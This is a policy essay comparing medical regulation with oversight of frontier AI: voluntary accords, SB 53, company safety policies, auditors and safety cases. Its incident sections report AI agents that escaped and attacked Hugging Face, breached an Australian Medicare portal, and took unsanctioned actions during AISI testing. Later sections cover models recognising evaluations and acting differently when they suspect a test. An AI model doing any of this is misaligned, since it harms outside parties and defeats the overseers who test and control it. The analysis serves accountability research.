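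Trump gave reporters a reason for leaving the checking to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This is regulator deference, and he has a point about the difficulty, since the government has few people who could do the work. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, presumably after it had happened. He also said the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), but none of the four steps lets one company examine another's models.

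For two months, the promises had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed on the deadlines below, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
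| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to argue for strict standards, but one that argues too hard could lose the contract, because each company chooses its own auditor, as device makers in the EU choose their notified body.

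Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did some of what the accord covers or had promised to, so it may change little at first. It could matter more in a lawsuit, because if a company publicly promises to prevent its models from hacking other systems and then doesn't, the victim's lawyers can measure its conduct against that promise.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers have also written their own safety policies. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three policies described conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model for lack of adequate safeguards. They expressed only an intention to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

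In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped this as a unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

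Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and the company heads make the same one for sharing the work. But it is much harder to hold Anthropic to the new promise. Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle compare a model's abilities with the company's safeguards and say it was time to pause. Now Anthropic also has to decide whether it is ahead, and a company can nearly always find some measure on which a rival is close behind. Anthropic can still slow down without a commitment, as it did when Amodei announced the six-week delay in November.

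The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It has since tightened other rules, including by requiring an alignment evaluation before its staff use a model widely.

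Suppose five companies each have a clause like this one, and the least careful releases a model with weak safeguards. The other four may then lower theirs to just above that level, and lower them again if the least careful company does. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind treats the security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole field, because strong security at one company does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. The EU's Code of Practice similarly exempts providers from its security commitment for models less capable than one anyone can download. Guarding such models would achieve little, but the commitment will cover fewer models as downloadable ones improve. The Code can also raise standards, because signatories must keep their safety frameworks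 "state-of-the-art". If one company develops a better test, the others may have to match it.

A company that uses one of these clauses does less because it expects that nobody will stop its rivals, so the clauses are not examples of relaxation. A stricter regulator could make relaxation worse, but if its rules applied to every developer, it would remove the reason for these clauses.

### Duties, means and incentives for each danger

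The table shows who has the duty, the means and the incentive to catch each of four dangers. The incentives are a matter of judgement, because no document establishes them.

| Danger | Developer | Outside auditor or evaluator | Governments | Businesses and users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | **Duty:** SB 53 and EU AI Act. **Means:** good. **Incentive:** fairly strong, from fines and the threat of a blocked release | **Duty:** only what its contract sets. **Means:** whatever access the developer allows. **Incentive:** reputation, but also keeping the client | **Duty:** the EU supervises under the AI Act; US review is voluntary under the June order. **Means:** some specialised tests. **Incentive:** strong | **Duty:** criminal law forbids the misuse itself. **Means:** few. **Incentive:** strong for likely victims |
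| Loss of control in training or internal use | **Duty:** SB 53, for catastrophic risk; EU duties mostly begin at sale. **Means:** the best of anyone. **Incentive:** mixed, because precautions slow the company down | **Duty:** none in law; the White House accord promises an auditor. **Means:** only by invitation. **Incentive:** as above | **Duty:** California receives summaries under SB 53. **Means:** almost none. **Incentive:** strong, once they know | **Duty:** none. **Means:** can detect an attack on their own systems. **Incentive:** strong |
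| Harm through deployed agents | **Duty:** reasonable care under injury law; SB 53 only for catastrophes. **Means:** can study the model but not every setting. **Incentive:** lawsuits, if victims can trace the harm | **Duty:** only what its contract sets. **Means:** rarely sees the finished product. **Incentive:** weak | **Duty:** existing regulators, such as the FDA for medical devices. **Means:** vary by industry. **Incentive:** moderate | **Duty:** reasonable care under injury law. **Means:** know the setting but can't examine the model. **Incentive:** fairly strong |
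| Slow harm to society | **Duty:** EU AI Act, in general terms. **Means:** sees only its own users. **Incentive:** weak, and sometimes the harm is profitable | **Duty:** none. **Means:** few. **Incentive:** weak | **Duty:** no specific one in SB 53 or the accord. **Means:** national statistics, which arrive late. **Incentive:** weak until voters notice | **Duty:** none. **Means:** each sees a small part. **Incentive:** weak |

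Misuse is the best-covered danger. Developers have all three parts, and governments have a strong reason to check them because weapons and cyberattacks threaten the state itself. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the American government will act on this danger even without a licensing law.

Slow harm is the clearest example of a risk that no one is clearly responsible for catching. Suppose people who use AI for most of their writing gradually become worse at judging arguments. A developer would see only its own customers, who might be happier than before. A government survey might detect the change after ten years but couldn't easily tell whether AI had caused it. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include effects on "society as a whole", so a provider arguably has a duty to consider this harm, but it would have little idea how to test for it before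 release.

Companies have a reason to catch some of the harm that deployed agents cause, because a business that sells a faulty AI service can lose customers and face lawsuits, and so can the developer. Companies think about this liability. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, who cites Reuters. These incentives work less well for the hospital's dosing error, which neither the hospital nor the developer could find alone.

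Loss of control inside a laboratory is the one danger that others depend entirely on the developer to catch. The developer has the means to do so, and California law gives it a duty if the danger is catastrophic. But careful containment slows research, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has skipped it until something escapes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, an AI system escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The model that mainly drove the attack was "an internal-only research model prototype" that OpenAI never intended to release.

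| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 26 | Start of the period that outside investigators later examined |
| July 11 | An intrusion is under way at Hugging Face |
| July 13 | End of the period that the investigators examined |
| July 16 | The public learns that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but not whose |
| July 21 | The public learns that the system was OpenAI's |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

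OpenAI should have been the first to notice what the agents were doing, because it was running the test and the activity was extensive. About 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says it has since investigated why its safeguards failed.

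Duball summarises a New York Times report that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the attack, and that the company had ignored them. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, the staff knew of the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. The accord's promise to give safety staff enough power is aimed at this problem.

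The evidence fits a company in a hurry better than one that relaxed because it trusted somebody else to check. OpenAI had no outside check on internal tests to rely on. The federal review covers models before release, so it would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the framework for the reviews wasn't finished until August.

As the victim, Hugging Face had the strongest incentive to notice the attack, but it could see only what happened on its own systems. The public account of July 16 described an autonomous attacker of unknown origin, and the public didn't learn whose it was until five days later.

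It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell any government. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because its agents were taking a test designed to make them hack, though the state could reply that the test wasn't designed to make them attack another company. The public can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

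OpenAI later invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to its offices, where they spent a total of six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). People had previously believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but the review found that about 700 had. This is good evidence that outside investigators with real access can correct a badly mistaken account.

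METR and Redwood Research came in only after the damage, and only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI could also remove material from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That is reassuring about what they saw, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything about the incident.

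OpenAI may also have to defend itself in court. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. They argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If they win, developers will have more reason to contain their internal tests, including tests of models they don't plan to sell.

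### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

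OpenAI could have noticed the breach in June by seeing what its agent was doing, and the Australian agency that ran the portal could have noticed it by spotting an intruder. The agency had the clearer duty because it was responsible for protecting the data. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. But an organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about, and this duty doesn't extend to whoever broke in.

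The three-month delay could have two causes. OpenAI may have taken most of that time to discover what its agent had done, which would mean its monitoring was poor. Or its monitoring may have caught the problem much earlier, and OpenAI may have been slow to tell the Australians. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how much each contributed to the delay.

SB 53 would have been little help, because a breach with minor effects falls far below its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a developer that did report one would report to an emergency office in California. The later White House accord includes a promise to prevent models from breaking into other systems, but none of its four steps requires a company to tell the owner of a system that its model has broken into.

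## Whether the medical evidence carries over to advanced AI

The medical studies measured how managers and officials responded to lawsuits, reviews and inspections. People at AI companies and agencies may respond to these pressures in much the same way. But some of the pressures are weaker in AI, and testing a model can reveal less than inspecting a factory.

### Review without legal protection

Rogers's results suggest that light review of medical devices did harm mainly because it came with legal protection. The medical record therefore gives less reason to worry about AI on this point, since no American agency approves AI models in a way that protects their developers in court. A developer that lets the government test its model gets no such protection either, so it is closer to the device makers in Rogers's 2015 round, where ending a light review had no detectable effect on safety.

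A developer could still gain some protection informally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside audits would help businesses show that they adopted AI with reasonable care, and might give developers evidence to use in court. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that American courts ask whether a precaution was reasonable, even if hardly anyone in the industry took it. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of the required care, although tugs commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that passed the usual audit could likewise lose in court if it had skipped a cheap precaution.

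Congress could give developers stronger protection from liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest federal certification modelled on nuclear law, where a cap on liability encourages companies to accept strict standards. Developers would then be in a similar position to the makers of approved devices, and the result would depend heavily on the quality of the review. Vaccine makers gained protection under a demanding regulator, without any measured harm. An AI regulator would probably start much weaker, since no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

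### Losses larger than the company

Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for such an accident at the maximum insurance it can get. Bankruptcy similarly limits what an AI developer can lose, without any special law. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Rogers found bigger safety improvements at larger device makers, which have more to lose in court, but every company is small compared with a $10 trillion loss.

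The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful that a heart valve maker's executives don't have. That reason may be weak, because each of them would bear a tiny share of the harm and may believe that a rival would cause it anyway.

Weak liability also makes an outside check less likely to backfire. In the model of the firm and the regulator, adding a regulator can let more defects through only if the firm would have found more than half of them by itself. Suppose a developer expects to pay so little for a catastrophe that, without a regulator, it would find only 8% of the flaws that could cause one. If a regulator then catches half of what the developer misses, the developer cuts its own rate to 4%, but the share of flaws that escape still falls from 92% to 48%. For the largest dangers, developers may be making little safety effort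 that a regulator could displace. This argument is weaker if developers already work hard on those dangers for reasons other than money, as their chief executives say they do.

### Harm before any outside check

A heart valve can't hurt a patient while it is on an engineer's bench, but Kierans and colleagues argue that a frontier model can become dangerous during training, as it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or get around controls. They also cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. We can learn almost nothing about the period before a model's release from the evidence on FDA review before sale. The main worry in that period also isn't that developers will relax, since they have no outside check to count on.

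Workplace inspection is a better comparison. Random inspections reduced injuries in California, and inspections of AI laboratories might reduce escapes by AI systems too. An inspector could check whether the machines used for testing can reach the internet and whether anyone is watching the logs.

Outside testing of AI can also cause harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Sagan's first warning about redundancy,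 that an added component can damage the whole system, therefore applies to this kind of testing, though it rarely applies to an FDA reviewer reading a file.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. It resumed most testing around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any developer relying on the paused tests had to do without them in the meantime.

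### Fewer outcomes to learn from

The FDA corrects some of its mistakes after approval, because many patients use each product and some report harm. AI use also produces plenty of evidence about common, modest failures, such as bad medical advice, but very little about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of ten years passing without one, and a developer could easily mistake those years for proof that its precautions worked.

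Safety evidence also goes out of date faster for AI than for medicine. The larger safety effects in Rogers's study took five to seven years to appear, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

AI has one advantage over medicine in that investigators can put a model back into the same situation as often as they like, which doctors cannot do with a patient. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this for AISI after the July incident, using simulated copies of the original test. They found similar problems in models from other developers. Investigators can therefore learn more from a near miss in AI than from one in a hospital, provided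 that they get access and the model behaves in the simulation as it did in the original test.

### Testers who rely on the developer

The companies that handled contaminated heparin mostly ran the same tests, so they all missed the same contaminant. Outside reviewers of AI can likewise miss what a developer missed if they rely on the developer's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's account of its own risks. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a weak argument in it but is unlikely to find a danger that Anthropic left out.

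Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

Evaluators can also miss a flaw when different developers' models have similar ones. If several models share the problem that AISI found in Mythos 5, an evaluator who compares a new model with its rivals may see nothing unusual.

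Researchers could measure how often developers and outside testers miss the same flaws. They could plant known flaws in a model, have both groups test it separately, and count the flaws that neither group found.

### Models that recognise tests

PIP's staff hid their cheap silicone when they knew that inspectors were coming. With AI, the product itself may respond to the inspection.

On December 2, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its findings on how well people can still oversee AI systems. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*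 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it reached the right answer or changed its behaviour. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate in real use, because a model that considers this just as often in real use can't use the thought to recognise a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an Anthropic measure that is closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviews each transcript from a set of automated tests, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.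 cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way those choices changed, or by how much. The test results are too reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too alarming if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

A small experiment supports the first possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, a model closely related to Mythos 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. With the same change, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison covers a single, rather obvious trap.

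The July incident supports the second. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. That belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

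Surprise inspections, one of the better remedies from medicine, work in factories because staff don't know the day in advance. They are less effective on a model that can recognise a test from its contents, whether or not anyone announced it. The developer's tests and the outsider's tests may then both miss the same bad behaviour, even if their methods are very different. AISI has listed test recognition as a limit on its results, along with the small number of scenarios it can try.

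### Weak rules for the businesses that adapt a model

A company can also relax because the law requires another company to make the product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, as the hospital did with its chatbot. The two companies act in this order:

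1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer and the specialist agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer invests in the system's performance and safety.
4. The specialist adds as much further performance and safety as it likes, and sells the product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

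The simplest version leaves out performance. If the developer brings safety to a level b and the specialist raises it to s, the product earns s. The developer's work costs b² and the specialist's costs (s − b)², so each improvement costs more than the last. If they split revenue evenly and there are no rules, the specialist gets half of any extra revenue and adds 0.25. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason, which brings safety to 0.50.

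Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a safety level the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything and can still just make a profit. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs.

Laufer and colleagues also consider a case where the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The developer then keeps contributing but takes most of the revenue, and safety is again 0.49. The table also includes their example of stronger rules on both companies.

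| Minimum safety level | Developer's share of revenue | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist, even split kept | 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 for the specialist, split renegotiated | 88% | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

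A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a lower minimum can reduce safety further. If the companies still split the revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 leads the developer to stop contributing, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some such minimum reduces safety.

Under the stronger rules, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Both would have liked to invest more from the start because a safer product sells for more, but the specialist moves last and would have cut back once the developer had spent its money. The rules prevent this, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. They solved nearly 50,000 versions that included performance and found both effects there too.

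The model assumes that customers pay more for safety and that the regulator can measure it exactly. It leaves out lawsuits and harm to outsiders. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. This last assumption is the most doubtful for AI, because a hospital that can't examine an AI system can't repair it. The hospital might have to abandon the product, and the developer would then lose revenue from it and have a reason to fix the system itself.

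For some products, the law already resembles the weak case. The FDA regulates the maker of an AI-enabled medical device, while SB 53 requires the developer of the underlying model to plan only for catastrophes. If the device gives a wrong dose, the maker has broken a rule written for that danger, but the model's developer has not.

### The evidence that outside testing helps

Brundage and colleagues argue that outside assessment makes developers safer. They say that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release, that developers then fixed them, and that developers credit outside review with improving their own evaluations. They add that companies may invest in safeguards earlier if they expect a review. Drug companies did something similar after 1962, but Brundage and colleagues cite no evidence that AI companies have.

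For the fixes, *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's own posts about working with the institutes. A company that reports a fix is probably telling the truth, but it also chooses which fixes to report. For the broader claim, the paper cites a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini of what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose AI products gave biased results. Publicity puts pressure on a company that a private test doesn't, and the American government keeps at least part of its testing secret. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more of it.

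A list of fixes also can't show whether the developer had relaxed its own testing. If a regulator catches half of the defects missed by the firm in the earlier model, it finds 10% of all defects when the firm keeps up its testing and 30% when the firm cuts back. The regulator would look more useful in the second case, even though more defects would reach the public.

British government figures are better evidence that developers don't relax when they expect others to catch dangers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings help developers strengthen their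 safeguards. Developers also had other reasons to strengthen them, and AISI could still get past the safeguards on every system it tested. But if companies had been neglecting this danger because they expected AISI to handle it, the safeguards would probably not have improved so much.

### Which medical findings carry over

Findings about how people respond to money and scrutiny carry over better than findings about what a check can detect.

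| Medical finding | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies respond to the threat of lawsuits | Yes, for harm that victims can trace and the company can pay for | A catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth |
| Light review is dangerous when it brings legal protection | Not yet | Testing gives developers no such protection, though Congress could change this |
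| Companies do more testing when a regulator demands evidence and can refuse approval | Probably, if a law creates such a regulator | American reviews are voluntary |
| Inspections reduce accidents | Probably for security and containment, less so for a model's behaviour | An inspector can see an open internet connection, but a model may recognise a test |
| Recalls rise when the same inspector keeps returning | Probably | Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so rotating them is hard |
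| Checks that use the same methods miss the same flaws | Yes, perhaps more than in medicine | Test recognition could defeat many tests at once |
| Reports of harm reveal flaws after sale | Only for common, modest harm | The first report of a catastrophe would come too late |

The finding about repeat visits could soon matter in practice. METR staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face for OpenAI and reviewed Anthropic's risk report within about two months of publishing the results. A developer that wanted a different evaluator each year would soon run short of qualified ones.

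The table doesn't include relaxation itself because none of the medical studies measured how much testing companies did. We therefore can't use them to estimate how much less an AI developer would test if it expected AISI to test as well. The developer's own records could provide an estimate if they showed how many staff and how much computing time went into safety tests before and after the outside testing began.

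## Ways to make someone answerable for each danger

A party is answerable for a danger when it has the duty, the means and the incentive to catch it. Making one party answerable can still do harm if it gives others a reason to be less careful. Medicine has tried naming individuals as responsible, while most proposals for AI rely on outside evaluators, courts or a federal agency.

### Named individuals in medicine

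Every company that sells a drug in the EU must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of harm from drugs already on sale. This person must live in the EU, oversee how the company collects and assesses reports of harm, and be available to regulators at any hour. Under EU guidelines, the company must give this person enough authority to improve its monitoring system. If a company neglects its monitoring duties for a drug with EU-wide approval, the European Commission can fine it up to 5% of its EU turnover. National law determines whether the qualified person also faces a penalty.

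Since May 2021, Article 15 of the EU medical device regulation has required manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must make sure that staff check devices before release, keep the technical file up to date and report serious incidents. The company may not punish the person for doing the job properly. But Article 15 doesn't expressly allow the person to stop a release, and it leaves penalties to the member states. EU rules for drug factories go further by requiring a "qualified person" to certify each batch of a drug before the company can sell it.

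A named person can assess only the reports that reach them. In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss drug maker Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme, including 15,161 about patients who had died. Roche had a qualified person to oversee drug safety, as the law required, but the reports had apparently never reached its drug safety staff. The European Medicines Agency later concluded that the reports didn't change its view of the drugs' safety.

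Executives can face criminal charges for their company's violations of American food and drug law. In 1971 and 1972, FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had left the cleaning to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors must prove that an executive's position carried the power to prevent or correct a violation, but not that the executive knew about it. Executives have a defence if they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

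The *Park* rule also covers drugs and devices, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2011 a federal judge sent four executives of the device maker Synthes to prison for five to nine months. The company had tested a bone cement on spine patients without the FDA's permission, and three patients had died during surgery.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these arrangements makes companies more careful. One American case is discouraging. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the *Park* rule over the drug's misleading marketing, and none went to prison. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes it had committed between 2007 and 2017.

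In AI, making a named person answerable would probably help most with loss of control inside a laboratory, where everyone else depends on the developer. One official could be required to certify that a test can't reach the internet, as a qualified person certifies a batch of pills. If OpenAI did ignore staff who raised concerns before the Hugging Face attack, a duty to object would not be enough, and the official would also need the power to cancel a test.

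If one person has to certify that a model is safe, the engineers might stop looking for problems because they think that is the certifier's job. The *Park* rule guards against this by holding liable every manager who could have prevented a violation. But the rule needs a violation that a jury can clearly recognise, such as the rats in the food warehouse in *Park*, and nobody has settled how well a developer must contain a model.

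### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outsiders, who report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

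This access makes evaluators much better able to find a danger, but they can't always tell the public about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

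Amodei uses banking as a precedent. American regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and these examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records. The regulators can fine a bank, remove its managers or order it to fix a weakness.

METR can do none of this. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant might also have to give up an audit over ties as close as METR's. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

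Even examiners with legal powers can come to share a bank's view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks. One employee told Beim that this had begun within weeks of their starting the job. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had noticed many of its problems but hadn't made the bank fix them.

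Some evidence from banking is more encouraging and suggests that close supervision did not make banks relax. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the examiners' time than banks of the same size in districts with bigger rivals. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans but were just as profitable and grew just as fast.

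If a model that METR has assessed later causes harm, Anthropic would answer for it, and METR would lose some of its reputation. That division is fair as long as METR has no power to stop Anthropic. But METR's involvement doesn't give Anthropic any new legal duty, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

### Safety cases and the authority to stop

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to show why the system is safe, so a missing test counts against the developer. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted the safety case for it.

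*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account, says the company now uses safety cases too. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures deal with dangers inside the laboratory, which most laws barely cover. The September pause is evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop training.

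But the company both writes and judges the safety case, and people who want to release a model will tend to find the argument for releasing it convincing. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers at BAE Systems had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports properly, and the Ministry of Defence had relied on both companies.

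In the Nimrod case, which is close to mutual reliance, three organisations each treated another's involvement as a reason for confidence. An outside reviewer would have helped only if they had read the reports and refused to accept them. At OpenAI, the person who can order a halt would similarly need protection from the managers whose project is stopped. The White House accord includes a promise of such authority, but the company decides how much is enough.

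### Liability without a compliance defence

Amodei's November essay addresses the question that decided Charles Riegel's case, arguing that regulation should not weaken existing injury law and that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and is often critical of Anthropic, agrees. Both think liability alone is not enough.

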